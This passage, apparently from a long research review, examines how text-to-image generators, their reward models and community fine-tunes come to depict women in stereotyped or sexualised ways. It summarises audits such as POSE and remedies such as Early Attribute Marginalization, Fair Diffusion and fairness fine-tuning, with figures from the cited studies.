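To see whether reward models inherit this, the team took 100 photographs of faces and used an editing model to strengthen or weaken 40 attributes one at a time. For PickScore, MPS and two versions of HPS, attractiveness correlated with the score more strongly than any other attribute did (0.49 to 0.68). For ImageReward it ranked fourth, at 0.30. It wasn't among the top five for plain CLIP or the LAION predictor, neither of which learned from choices between images. The edits may have altered more than one attribute at a time, but the newest HPS also gave higher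 scores to more attractive faces in unedited photographs (a correlation of 0.35).

Leaderboards such as LMArena rank image generators by visitors' votes between pairs of images, using Elo ratings like those in chess. Mannering and colleagues simulated such a leaderboard with their participants' rankings. When they matched the more attractive AI faces against the less attractive real ones, the AI faces led by 124 points, equivalent to winning about two comparisons in three. When they matched the more attractive real faces against the less attractive AI ones, the real faces led by 12 points. They chose these match-ups to show that attractiveness can skew the rankings, so the results don't measure how distorted any actual leaderboard is.

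The study is relevant because raters rewarded attractiveness, which nobody had asked them to judge, and most of the scores reproduced that preference. It doesn't measure sexualisation directly, because an attractive face is not a sexualised picture and close-ups of faces don't show dress or posture.

### Whether fine-tuning has the same effect

Abdel Magid and colleagues didn't test fine-tuning, partly because they lacked the computing power. It might not give the same result, because the two procedures use a score differently. The noise search moves towards a very high-scoring picture, even if the generator would rarely make it normally, whereas fine-tuning changes how often the generator makes each kind of picture.

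A standard form of fine-tuning, which Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*, describe, maximises the average score minus a penalty of strength β for departing from the original model. The ideal solution is

p_new(x | c) ∝ p_old(x | c) × exp[R(x, c) / β]

Suppose a model shows a half-dressed woman in 5% of its pictures for some prompt. If the exponential factor is on average three times as large for those pictures as for the rest, fine-tuning raises their share to about 14%. If the average factor is the same for both groups, the share stays at 5%, even if the best-scoring picture happens to show a half-dressed woman. The noise search is therefore decent evidence of the effect's direction but poor evidence of its size.

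Li and colleagues come closest to a direct test. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 directly on the Pick-a-Pic choices, without using PickScore, and ran an NSFW checker on the output. For prompts from Pick-a-Pic, the share of images flagged rose from 4.4% to 5.4% with their method and to 5.8% with an older one. For the tamer HPS prompts, it rose from 1.0% to 1.3% with both methods.

All four changes are in the expected direction but small. If the team made one image for each of the roughly 3,500 HPS prompts, the last rise amounts to about ten pictures, which could easily be chance. The figures also combine all prompts, including those for dragons and landscapes, and don't separate women from men, so a sizeable effect on pictures of women could be hidden in them.

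Other experiments show that fine-tuning a generator on a score shifts its images toward what the score rates highly, though none of them measured nudity. Mannering and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPS and a small face generator on PickScore. In both cases, the faces became more attractive, younger and more often female as training went on. The noise search also increased attractiveness. When they ran it with HPS on the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", predicted attractiveness on PixArt-α rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale of 0 to 1.

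Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *From Preferences to Prejudice*, fine-tuned a video generator using three scoring models and measured how often women appeared when the prompt didn't specify gender. Before fine-tuning, women made up about 10% of the people shown. Their share fell to 4% with HPS version 2.0, which scores men higher, and rose to 39% with version 2.1 and 31% with PickScore, which both score women slightly higher.

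Fine-tuning passes on scoring models' other preferences, so it probably passes on a preference for undress too. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* also warns that training on PickScore may produce more NSFW images from innocent prompts, but does not measure this. No published study appears to have fine-tuned a generator on PickScore and compared the change in sexualisation for women and men, so the size of the effect in ordinary models is unknown.

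### Proposed remedies

Abdel Magid and colleagues call for better data collection and training but don't test any specific change. Taylor and colleagues want developers to give up the idea of one universal measure of beauty and to document whose taste a score represents.

Mannering and colleagues suggest asking raters about fidelity instead of personal taste, which weakened the attractiveness bias but did not remove it. They also recommend studying the procedure in which ImageReward's raters describe and grade each picture before ranking it, because this may explain ImageReward's weaker bias.

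For existing reward models they propose a correction. It replaces the score S with Ŝ = S + β₀A + β₁, where A is the predicted attractiveness of the face, and chooses β₀ and β₁ to minimise

‖S − Ŝ‖² + λ I(A; Ŝ)

The first term keeps the new score close to the old one. I(A; Ŝ) is the mutual information, which is zero when attractiveness and the score are independent, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. For the newest HPS and pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, this reduced the score's correlation with attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09. In principle, skin exposure could replace A, but the team didn't try that. The correction would also need to switch off when a prompt asks for something like swimwear.

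Cai and colleagues argue that a neutral score isn't enough when the generator is already skewed. They trained a reward model on pairs in which the picture of a woman was always preferred, and fine-tuning with it raised the share of women in their videos from 10% to 35%. A score that penalises unrequested undress would apply the same idea to sexualisation. Reward-based training can suppress nudity in general, as in *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026), which used it to cut NudeNet detections on the I2P prompts from 646 to 15.

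## When pose and dress are decided during generation, and how to correct them

Training data and reward models affect how often a generator shows women posing, but how a single picture turns out depends on the sampling process, which usually turns noise into an image over 20 to 50 steps. The early steps settle the layout, including the position of the body, and later steps add the face and other details. A stereotyped pose can therefore be in place before there is a recognisable face. Chakraborty and colleagues, whose POSE audit supplied the earlier example of the vet, used this order to reduce depiction bias without retraining the model.

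### What the early steps settle

Noise hides small features more than large ones because random errors partly cancel out over a large area. Averaging over n independent values shrinks the noise by a factor of √n. If a torso covers 400 points of the compressed image and an eye covers four, that factor is 20 for the torso and 2 for the eye. The network can learn to place a torso at noise levels that completely obscure an eye, so bodies take shape first. By the time the eyes appear, too little noise remains to move the body.

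Yu and Lu (2026), in *CAST*, measured when the layout forms in three recent models. At every step they computed the model's current prediction of the finished picture and used CLIP to score how well it matched the prompt. The match improved steeply, then levelled off after about 11% of the process in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 14% in Qwen-Image-2512 and 21% in FLUX.2-dev, by which point the predictions already showed the main layout. *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) looks inside the network instead and finds that the layout stabilises slightly later, at 20 to 30% of the process for Stable Diffusion 2.

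CLIP's match with the prompt is an indirect measure of pose, which the prompt usually leaves open. Chakraborty and colleagues got more direct evidence by tracking how far the layouts diverged in the audit's same-noise pairs of a man and a woman. The difference reached 80% of its final size after 11 or 12% of the steps in Stable Diffusion 2.0, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, and after 25% in PixArt-Σ. The requested gender became recognisable in 90% of the intermediate guesses after 26% of the steps in Stable Diffusion 2.0, 21% in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 35% in PixArt-Σ, so layout came first in these three models. In FLUX.1, gender reached that level after 11% of the steps, so the two formed together.

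They also switched the gender word partway through generation, using one gender's prompt for the early steps and the other's for the rest. The finished pictures kept 57 to 81% of the first prompt's layout. In FLUX.1, only half of the pictures showed the gender named in the second prompt.

### How POSE measures depiction

Chakraborty and colleagues drew their list of details to compare from the pictures themselves, because an audit that checks only for smiles, for example, would miss a tendency to show only men holding tools. They chose 20 occupations, from electricians (2.9% women in the US) to hairdressers (92.1%), and generated 50 man-woman pairs for each occupation with every model. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a model that can interpret images, described each picture under eight headings, such as activity, gaze, clothing and objects. They instructed it to call the subject "the person" and never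 to mention or infer gender.

The team grouped similar phrases into 533 to 599 visual details per generator. They fixed the list before comparing women with men, so they could not select details for showing a gap. Gemini then checked every picture for every detail.

For a detail k and an occupation p, the gap Δ(p, k) is the share of women's pictures that show the detail minus the share of men's. The same calculation for plain portraits, whose prompts name no occupation, gives the gender-only part, Δ(∅, k). The role-specific part is what the occupation adds:

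Δ(p, k) − Δ(∅, k)

If women smiled 20 percentage points more often than men in plain portraits and 35 points more often in portraits of engineers, 20 points of the engineer gap would come from gender alone and the other 15 would be specific to the role.

To summarise hundreds of gaps, the team scored each picture on how closely it resembled the generator's usual way of showing women. For each occupation, they learned that pattern from the other 19, so that no occupation defined its own stereotype. The main version of the score covers structure, their term for activity, gaze, body position, framing and objects. The effect size is the average difference in score between the woman and the man in a pair, divided by the standard deviation of those differences.

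It was 0.42 for Stable Diffusion 2.0, 0.61 for Stable Diffusion 3.5, 0.56 for FLUX.1 and 0.83 for PixArt-Σ. If the differences follow a bell curve, the woman has the more stereotypically feminine layout in about 66% of pairs at 0.42 and 80% at 0.83, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

### What the audit found

In all four generators, women were less likely than men to be doing a task or looking down at their work, and more likely to be idle, posing or framed as in a portrait. Men more often appeared with tools of the job, such as hoses, mops and gavels, and with watches and glasses unrelated to it. PixArt-Σ showed the man working more than the woman in 18 of the 20 occupations, including some in which most workers are women.

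The structural gap tended to be larger in occupations with fewer women. The correlation was between −0.40 and −0.65 and was statistically significant in three of the four generators. But the occupations with the largest gaps differed between generators, so we can learn little about one generator by auditing another.

Chakraborty and colleagues found no posture gap in plain portraits and conclude that the role creates it. They acknowledge that the gaps in task and posing are zero there by construction, since a plain portrait contains no work task. Head position is better evidence, because a gap could have appeared in plain portraits and didn't.

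Women looked younger than men, and in three of the generators this age gap was wider in better-paid jobs. PixArt-Σ had the largest average gap, but the gap was not linked to pay. Its widest gap was 23.7 years, for janitors.

Doubling the guidance value widened the structural gap, raising the effect size from 0.41 to 0.60 in FLUX.1 and from 0.51 to 0.57 in Stable Diffusion 3.5. We would expect this if guidance exaggerates whatever sets pictures of women apart.

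The direction of these gaps is more certain than their size. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered the same questions about 200 pairs from Stable Diffusion 3.5, every key gap had the same direction as in Gemini's answers. But women were 19 points less likely than men to be performing a task in Claude's answers, and only 6 points less likely in Gemini's. No human raters checked the pictures.

### Three popular image generators

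Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026) used human coders for part of their study, *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*. They collected 1,344 portraits from DALL·E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and Stable Diffusion XL in March and April 2025. For 576 of these, the prompt asked for "a person", "a warm person" or "a competent person". The prompts for the other 768 specified a man or a woman, so the team could compare how the generators portrayed each.

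Women made up 73% of the people generated for the prompt "person" but 23% for "competent person". Stable Diffusion XL produced 64 men and no women for "competent person". The researchers had predicted a surplus of men for "person", and they suggest that developers' attempts to correct earlier bias may have caused the surplus of women.

When the prompt specified gender, men's faces filled 13% of the picture on average and women's 10%. Weinmann and colleagues point to earlier research in which less prominent faces drew viewers' attention to the body and away from the mind. Women's heads also tilted further to the side, by 7.7 degrees compared with 5.6 for men. Nearly everyone smiled in the DALL·E and Stable Diffusion XL images, and women smiled more intensely than men. Midjourney produced two smiling people in total.

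DALL·E came closest to an even split for "person", with 48% women, yet it had the largest differences between women and men in face size and head tilt. The 48% is based on only 64 pictures, so the exact balance is uncertain, but a generator can evidently produce fairly similar numbers of women and men and still show them differently.

### Rebalancing who appears

Most methods for reducing gender bias change the proportions of women and men. *Fair Diffusion* (Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, 2023) does this during sampling. When a prompt mentions an occupation on a prepared list, the method chooses a gender at random, with equal probability, and adds a guidance term that pushes the picture towards "female person" and away from "male person", or the reverse. In tests on 150 occupations with Stable Diffusion 1.5, the median share of women moved to within four percentage points of 50%, both in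 occupations that had skewed male and in those that had skewed female.

Friedrich and colleagues note approvingly that the overall composition stays the same, but this is a drawback for correcting depiction bias. Under the published settings, the extra guidance begins only after 10 of 50 steps, when most of the layout is already in place. The tests also used prompts for "a photo of the face", which leave little space in the image to show posture or tools.

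In *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, Shen, Du and colleagues (2023) changed the model's weights instead. During training, the model generates a batch of pictures and a classifier estimates the gender of each face. The method selects which faces to change so that the batch matches a target such as 50:50 with the smallest total change, then adjusts the weights accordingly. A second part of the loss is meant to keep the rest of the picture much as it was. It penalises departures from the original picture, with a weaker penalty on faces that need to change gender.

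On 50 occupations that weren't in the training data, the average difference between the shares of women and men fell from 0.67 to 0.23, or from roughly an 84:16 split to 62:38. Correcting race at the same time reduced the gender difference to 0.16, but the share of people who looked older than about 39 also fell, from 20% to 15%. This is possibly because the added women look younger than the men they replace, though the team didn't test that explanation. Adding age as another target restored the age balance.

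Rewriting the prompt is easier but less dependable. In *How well can Text-to-Image Generative Models understand Ethical Natural Language Interventions?*, Bansal, Yin and colleagues (2022) appended a sentence saying that anyone can do the job "irrespective of their gender". On a scale where 0 is an even split and 1 means only one gender appears, Stable Diffusion's score fell from 0.84 to 0.71 when CLIP rated the images, and from 0.82 to 0.68 when people did. But adding "if honesty is the best policy" lowered the human-rated score even more, to 0.53, while CLIP's score rose to 0.93. The human ratings covered only two professions, so chance probably played a large part. Bansal and colleagues say they aren't proposing this as a practical remedy.

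A single adjective can have a bigger effect. *Beyond the Prompt* (Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues, 2025) found that men made up 67% of the surgeons FLUX.1 generated when the prompt was for a "corporate" portrait, and 5% when it was for a "beautiful" one. Qwen-Image generated every surgeon as a man, whatever the adjective.

Many newer generators, including Qwen-Image and FLUX.2, use a language model to interpret the prompt, guided by built-in instructions called a system prompt. Park, An and colleagues (2025) found in *Aligned but Stereotypical?* that specifying one characteristic can make others more stereotyped. For example, "a female civil engineer" often produced a white woman with blonde hair. Their remedy, FairPro, has the language model list likely stereotypes for each prompt and write new instructions that avoid them. It keeps the gender the user requested and varies age, ethnicity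 and appearance, and it hardly affects how well the pictures match their prompts. Of these methods, it comes closest to addressing the problem of the woman vet, but the team measured demographic variety, not what the people in the pictures were doing.

Rebalancing who appears in generated images can work. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) reports that shifting the prompt's numerical vectors towards different genders and races made FLUX's results more even. In *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, Contreras (2025) found that the best of 13 commercial models came close to parity. But rebalancing does not change how a woman is depicted when the user has asked for one.

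Chakraborty and colleagues tested whether two of these methods could reduce depiction bias anyway. Appending an instruction to the prompt removed only 14 to 18% of the role-specific gap. They also gave Fair Diffusion the details found using POSE, to push each gender away from its stereotype. In Stable Diffusion 2.0, this reversed some stereotypes, for instance by having the woman mop while the man stood idle. The reversed gaps cancelled out the remaining ones in the average, so the effect size fell to 0.02 even though the total size of the role-specific gaps, ignoring direction, rose to 129% of the original.

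### Averaging the early steps

The team's own remedy, Early Attribute Marginalization (EAM), gives women and men a common layout. Take a request for a woman working as a chef. At each of the first K steps, the sampler computes one prediction for "a woman working as a chef" and one for "a man working as a chef", and follows the average:

v = ½ [v(x, man) + v(x, woman)]

From step K + 1 onwards, the model follows only the requested prompt. A request for a man is handled the same way, so if both pictures start from the same noise, they are identical until the switch. The method doesn't require retraining the model or listing the stereotypes in advance.

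Each prediction corresponds to the gradient of a log probability, as in the earlier formula for the score. Leaving guidance aside, averaging the two therefore gives

½ ∇ log p(x | man) + ½ ∇ log p(x | woman) = ∇ log √[p(x | man) × p(x | woman)]

so the early steps favour layouts that are reasonably likely for both. Suppose the man would be cooking in 80% of pictures and posing in the rest, while the woman would be cooking in 40%. Multiplying the probabilities, taking square roots and rescaling gives 62% cooking for both. This is simplified, because it treats all cooking layouts as one, but it shows that the gap can close from both sides.

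A larger K equalises more of the picture but leaves fewer steps in which to produce the right gender. The team used the largest tested K that kept gender recognition within two points of normal, which was 20 of 50 steps for Stable Diffusion 2.0, 10 of 28 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 8 of 20 for PixArt-Σ. No tested value met this standard for FLUX.1, so they used the smallest, 6 of 28. They then generated 1,000 new pairs with each model.

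| Generator | Structural effect size before | After EAM | Role-specific gap removed | Pictures with the requested gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 62% | 95.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.61 | 0.02 | 72% | 99.9% |
| FLUX.1 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 58% | 98.6% |
| PixArt-Σ | 0.83 | 0.14 | 60% | 100% |

The effect size fell by 79 to 97%, with about 1.2 times the usual computation. The drop in the role-specific gap looks smaller because this measure adds up the sizes of hundreds of small gaps, so opposite gaps can't cancel and chance differences always keep the total above zero. In Stable Diffusion 2.0, the remaining gap was no larger than chance would produce. In the other three models it was 11 to 20 points above that level, so some real bias remained.

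Both averaging and sharing the early steps matter. When a single gender's prompt controlled those steps in FLUX.1, the structural gap shrank about as much, but only 76% of the pictures showed the requested gender. Starting with "a person" had a similar problem, reducing gender accuracy by 9 to 11 points across the four generators. An earlier study, *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (Wu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2023), helps explain this. It compared pictures from prompts that differed only in whether they described a person, a woman or a man, and found that the "person" pictures consistently looked more like those of men.

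EAM has side effects. Depending on the generator, women performed a task 3 to 10 points more often, but men 2 to 6 points less often. Sometimes both ended up posing. Perceived skin tone changed in about half the pairs, and Claude rated more women's gender as unclear (up from 13% to 21% in Stable Diffusion 3.5). Large gaps also remained in a few occupations, including engineers in PixArt-Σ, where the effect size fell only from 1.42 to 0.74.

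### Clothing and nudity

Clothing and expression were harder to correct. Chakraborty and colleagues group them with jewellery as presentation, and found a gap there about twice as large as the structural one. EAM reduced it by only 13 to 28%. Much of this detail forms after the switch, when the sampler follows only the woman's prompt. The age gap fell by 29 to 40%, and women wore jewellery slightly more often than before. Some differences in dress, such as how formal the clothes were, shrank considerably, so the early steps must have some influence on what people wear.

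These results don't show whether EAM reduces sexualised clothing. The tests covered only images of people at work, where the gap in bare shoulders seen in plain portraits had already disappeared, and didn't include NudeNet or any other NSFW classifier.

A model could score perfectly on this audit and still produce frequent nudity, as long as it showed women and men undressed equally often. Chakraborty and colleagues think the remaining differences in presentation and age need a correction in the later steps, but they haven't built one. Guidance away from unsafe content also acts during sampling, but it targets nudity directly.

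## Why fine-tuning carries the base model's habits forward

Corrections that act during sampling, such as EAM, leave the model's weights unchanged, so anyone who trains those weights further starts with the uncorrected habits. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, counted 232,164 models and related files on the sharing site CivitAI. About 94% were adapters, which are used on top of a base model, so the base model's weights affect nearly everything shared there.

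### What the new images leave alone

Fine-tuning normally uses the same denoising loss as pre-training, on far fewer pictures. Each step changes the weights to reduce the error on those pictures. If none of them shows a person, the way the model poses people doesn't affect the error, so the loss provides no signal for changing it.

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, give a simple case in which this holds exactly. A linear classifier multiplies an input x by its weights w. One training step on x, with correct label y (0 or 1), changes w by

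−η [σ(w·x) − y] x

where η is the step size and σ turns the score into a probability. Every change is a multiple of some training input. If there are fewer training examples than x has components, some directions v are at right angles to all of them, and w·v is the same after training as before. A classifier that was oversensitive to v stays oversensitive to it.

In a diffusion model, the update to a weight matrix has a similar form, an error signal times the layer's input. The protection is much weaker, though, because a single picture supplies thousands of inputs to a layer, and many of them resemble inputs from other subjects. This overlap allows a style learned from landscapes to appear on a person, but it also means that fine-tuning can change habits nobody meant to change.

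### How an adapter changes the weights

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced the most common type of adapter, originally for language models. Full fine-tuning may change every number in a weight matrix W₀. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, keeps W₀ fixed and learns two thin matrices whose product it adds:

W = W₀ + BA

Take a matrix of 1280 × 1280, which holds 1,638,400 weights. At rank 16, B is 1280 × 16 and A is 16 × 1280, so training adjusts 2 × 16 × 1280 = 40,960 numbers, or 2.5% as many. For an input x the layer now computes

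W₀x + BAx

The first term is the base model's response, unchanged. B starts as all zeros, so the adapted model is identical to the base model before the first training step. Users can later recover the base model by subtracting BA.

An adapter doesn't have to inherit the base model's habits. BA can cancel part of W₀ if doing so helps fit the training images, and a low rank is less restrictive than it sounds. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two was enough to adapt GPT-3, whose matrices are up to 12,288 wide. An adapter keeps the base model's habits mainly because cancelling them doesn't help it fit its training data.

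Suppose a base model asked for "a woman" shows her posing 60% of the time, and someone trains a watercolour adapter for it on 200 landscape paintings, with captions about hills, lakes and weather. The adapter learns soft edges, visible paper and pale washes, but the paintings contain no people, so training does not correct the posing. Given the same prompt, the adapted model will probably produce watercolours in which she still poses about 60% of the time. That share could change, because the landscapes may make small figures in outdoor clothes more likely. Adding "watercolour" to the prompt would also bring in the base model's existing associations with watercolours of women.

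Some adapters rely even more on the base model. Concept Sliders, which turn one attribute such as age up or down, change only the attention layers. *FreeSliders* (2025) describes how the sampler can also use the original weights until a chosen step and apply the slider only from then on. Because the early steps determine the body's position, poses in images made with a late-starting slider come almost entirely from the base model.

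### The text encoder

Many fine-tuning recipes leave the text encoder fixed, so the word "woman" still produces the same vectors, with whatever associations they carry. Friedrich and colleagues found links between gender and occupation in Stable Diffusion's CLIP model itself, and the links grew stronger when they added words for ethnicity.

Even when the text encoder is fixed, the denoising network can learn to draw something different from the same vectors. The encoder isn't always fixed, though. *DreamTuner* (2023), which learns a subject from a single image, trains the CLIP text encoder along with everything else.

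### DreamBooth and the base model's own pictures

*DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method for teaching a model one particular subject from three to five photos. The captions pair a rare string of letters, here V, with an ordinary noun, as in "a V dog". The noun lets the model use what it has already learned about dogs to show this dog in new positions. With "a V woman", the model takes her face from the photos and many of her poses from the base model's associations with "woman".

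Training on so few photos causes two problems. The model begins to forget what other dogs look like, which Ruiz and colleagues call language drift, and its pictures become less varied. Their solution was to have the unmodified base model generate about 1,000 pictures of "a dog" and mix them into the training. For a woman, the loss becomes

E[ w_t ‖x̂_θ(x_t, "a V woman") − x‖² + λ w_t′ ‖x̂_θ(x′_t′, "a woman") − x′‖² ]

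Here x is one of the user's photos, x′ is a picture generated by the base model, and x̂_θ is the network's estimate of the clean picture. The w terms are weights that depend on the noise level. λ, usually 1, sets how much the second part counts, which Ruiz and colleagues call the prior-preservation loss.

If the base model shows women posing in 60% of its pictures, about 600 of the 1,000 training targets show a woman posing. The second term has little effect at first, because the model already produces such pictures. Its effect grows as the weights move away from the base model, so it counteracts any change in how the model depicts "a woman", including an improvement. Class pictures made with strong guidance could be even more skewed than the base model's unguided output.

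That argument is based on the training loss, and Ruiz and colleagues didn't test it on people. Their 30 subjects were objects and animals, for which keeping the base model's defaults is mostly harmless.

### Merged checkpoints

Hobbyists also make new checkpoints without any training, by averaging the weights of existing ones. If two checkpoints come from the same base model, their weights are W₀ + Δ₁ and W₀ + Δ₂, where each Δ is the change from fine-tuning. A mix with proportions a and 1 − a is

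a(W₀ + Δ₁) + (1 − a)(W₀ + Δ₂) = W₀ + aΔ₁ + (1 − a)Δ₂

Merging two checkpoints fine-tuned from the same base model keeps the base weights at full strength but shrinks any change that only one checkpoint has. If one creator has trained a checkpoint to show women posing less often, an equal merge with an ordinary checkpoint halves that change in the weights, though not necessarily its effect on the images, because the network isn't linear. A change that both checkpoints share stays at full strength, so merging also preserves habits that several creators have added independently.

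### Faster students of slower models

Distillation trains a "student" model to imitate a "teacher". In image generation the aim is usually speed, with the student generating an image in one to four steps instead of the dozens the teacher needs. The student can inherit the teacher's habits both through its weights, which often start as a copy of the teacher's, and through its training targets, which also come from the teacher.

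In *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models*, Gandikota and Bau (2025) trained adapters on Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and attached them, unchanged, to four distilled versions of the model. A watercolour adapter raised the pictures' CLIP score for the style by 34% on SDXL and by 28 to 39% on the distilled versions. The adapters could hardly have worked this well if distillation had rearranged the model's internal concepts.

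The students did produce less varied images than the base model. They fixed most of the composition in the first step, whereas the base model took about 30% of its steps to do so. This loss of variety could make a common pose nearly universal, though Gandikota and Bau didn't measure that.

Distillation seems to make demographic bias somewhat worse. *BiasIG* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the sex, race and age of generated people with population and workforce statistics, using prompts that didn't specify them. On a scale where higher means less biased, SDXL scored 89.3 and its three distilled versions 87.8, 86.9 and 85.8. These gaps are larger than they look because the scale is compressed. If the target were an even split between women and men, a model that drew only men would still score 85 for sex.

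*BIGbench* (2024) suggests that distillation amplifies bias because student models learn common cases better than rare ones, and because compressing a large model into a smaller one discards unusual features. The second explanation doesn't apply to the many distilled image models that have the same architecture as their teacher. *What is Left After Distillation?* (2024) found that distilled classifiers and language models can be fairer than their teachers, so distillation doesn't always amplify bias.

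In *Haste Makes Waste?*, Ziv and Sharif (2026) ran 1,000 explicit prompts through two teacher models and their four-step students and counted the images that each of two detectors flagged for nudity.

| Model | Flagged by NudeNet | Flagged by Stable Diffusion's safety checker |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (teacher) | 24.3% | 54.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo (student) | 32.3% | 66.5% |
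| FLUX Dev (teacher) | 25.6% | 61.1% |
| FLUX SCFM (student) | 32.8% | 70.7% |

Part of the rise may come from using fewer steps. When Ziv and Sharif cut FLUX Dev itself from 50 steps to 16, NudeNet's detection rate rose from 25.6% to 28.1%, although it barely changed for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. They also found that existing methods for erasing nudity worked less well on the students.

These figures come from prompts for sexual content, so they measure how readily a model complies with such requests. They don't show that a student model generates images of undressed women more often when the prompt is neutral.

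### Tests in image generators

Controlled tests of inheritance in diffusion models are scarce, and none seems to have measured sexualised posing or dress before and after fine-tuning on unrelated images. In the closest study, *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) mainly tested whether edits to a model survive later training. As a control, they also fine-tuned unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 and checked the gender of the people it depicted in six jobs.

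Three of the runs used 1,220 captioned images in the style of the manga *Naruto*. One trained all the weights, and the other two trained only the text encoder, with LoRA or a variant called DoRA. The DreamBooth run used pictures of objects and pets.

| Job | Before | All weights | LoRA | DoRA | DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Teacher | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
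| Housekeeper | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Farmer | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Lawyer | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Hairdresser | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.78 |

The paper defines these numbers as distances from an even split, but that can't be right, since such a distance couldn't exceed 0.5. They look like the share of the gender usually associated with each job, where 0.5 is an even split.

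The average skew hardly changed in three of the four runs. The DreamBooth run is closest to the watercolour example because its training pictures contained no people. With about 30 images per job, the figure for any one job can easily shift by 0.1 by chance, and even DoRA's lower average might be due to chance. The test is small and measures who appears in the images, so it supports the general mechanism but provides little evidence about how women look.

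Comparisons of published models are larger but harder to interpret. *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) found that models tuned for art styles were more biased than general-purpose ones. But it tested them with prompts for 100 random objects, and its measure of bias included adding things the prompt hadn't mentioned and drawing objects that a classifier failed to recognise. A model tuned for an art style could do badly on that measure for reasons unrelated to stereotypes. Wagner and Cetinic did look at women when they compared popular community checkpoints with their base models, but their comparison can't separate inherited habits from those that the creators' own images added.

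### Earlier evidence from classifiers and language models

Most of the research on inherited bias predates the current generators. Salman and colleagues planted a bias in an image classifier by adding a small yellow square to some of the dog pictures in its training set. They then fine-tuned the classifier for other tasks on pictures without squares, but adding a square to a picture could still make the classifier give the wrong answer.

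They then put squares on the new training images at random, so that a square predicted nothing. This removed the bias when they trained all the layers, but not when they trained only the last one.

In another experiment, similar to the watercolour case, they trained a classifier on pictures in which dogs, but never cats, appeared with people, then fine-tuned it on pictures of dogs and cats without people. A person in the picture still affected the classifier's answers, even when they had fine-tuned every layer.

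By contrast, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, found that the fine-tuning data explained most of the bias in a language model they fine-tuned to guess people's occupations from online biographies. Reducing bias in the model before fine-tuning barely helped, and surgeons described as "he" were still 1.3 times as likely to be labelled correctly as those described as "she". An older study, *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), had more success reducing bias before fine-tuning.

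Salman's and Steed's findings are compatible. Steed's dataset had over 400,000 biographies, all about what the test measured, so the new data could easily override the old. Salman's dog and cat pictures contained nothing about people. A landscape adapter is much closer to Salman's case.

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, asked how much the fine-tuning data would have to change. When women made up 20% of the people with bags under their eyes in the 1,024 fine-tuning images, the false positive rate of a classifier for eye bags was 46 percentage points higher for men than for women. Raising the women's share to 30% cut that gap to 27 points with no loss of accuracy, and raising it to 40% cut the gap to 5 points with a small loss.

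They also measured how many ordinary fine-tuning images it took before the starting model's bias stopped mattering. It took about 512 for earrings and about 4,096 for eye bags. A hobbyist's few dozen pictures are far fewer than either, although the numbers for a generator could be quite different.

Steed and colleagues had tried rebalancing too, and it didn't work on their pre-trained model. They point out that using equal numbers of "he" and "she" biographies doesn't change the rest of the wording, which can also differ by gender. The same could happen with pictures, since a dataset with equal numbers of women and men would do little about posing if the women in it still posed more.

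### Choosing the fine-tuning data

Wang and Russakovsky's result suggests that fine-tuning an image model on a modest number of well-chosen pictures could overwrite a default without a cleaner base model. The watercolour set would need paintings of women who are dressed and busy with something, and of men doing similar things. This is an extrapolation, because Wang and Russakovsky studied classifiers, trained every layer, and explicitly left stereotyped depiction and NSFW content out of their conclusions.

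There is some evidence from image generators that further training can override a default. *Training Unbiased Diffusion Models From Biased Dataset* (2024) describes a single demonstration in which Stable Diffusion, fine-tuned on about 50 reference images with a loss designed to counter bias, produced a man for the prompt "nurse". Shen and colleagues' fairness training, which brought 50 occupations much closer to an even split, is firmer evidence, but both methods changed who appears in the images.

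The captions probably matter as much as the pictures. If every added painting has a caption like "a woman mending a net", the model can learn what mending a net looks like and keep its old default for "a woman". Some captions should therefore leave out the activity, as users' prompts do. With DreamBooth, the trainer can also replace the base model's 1,000 class pictures with selected ones, since the loss works with any pictures of the class.

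The choice of base model matters too, but published rankings conflict. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) found more gender skew across occupations in SDXL than in Stable Diffusion 1.5, while SDXL is the less biased model on Luo and colleagues' combined score for sex, race and age. A more direct check is to generate pictures from the same neutral prompts and seeds before and after fine-tuning and compare what the women are wearing and doing.

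## What community fine-tuning adds

An adapter trained on landscapes may not change how the base model draws women, but many hobbyists fine-tune on pictures of women. Civitai is the main site for sharing the results. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) puts its membership at about 3 million in November 2024.

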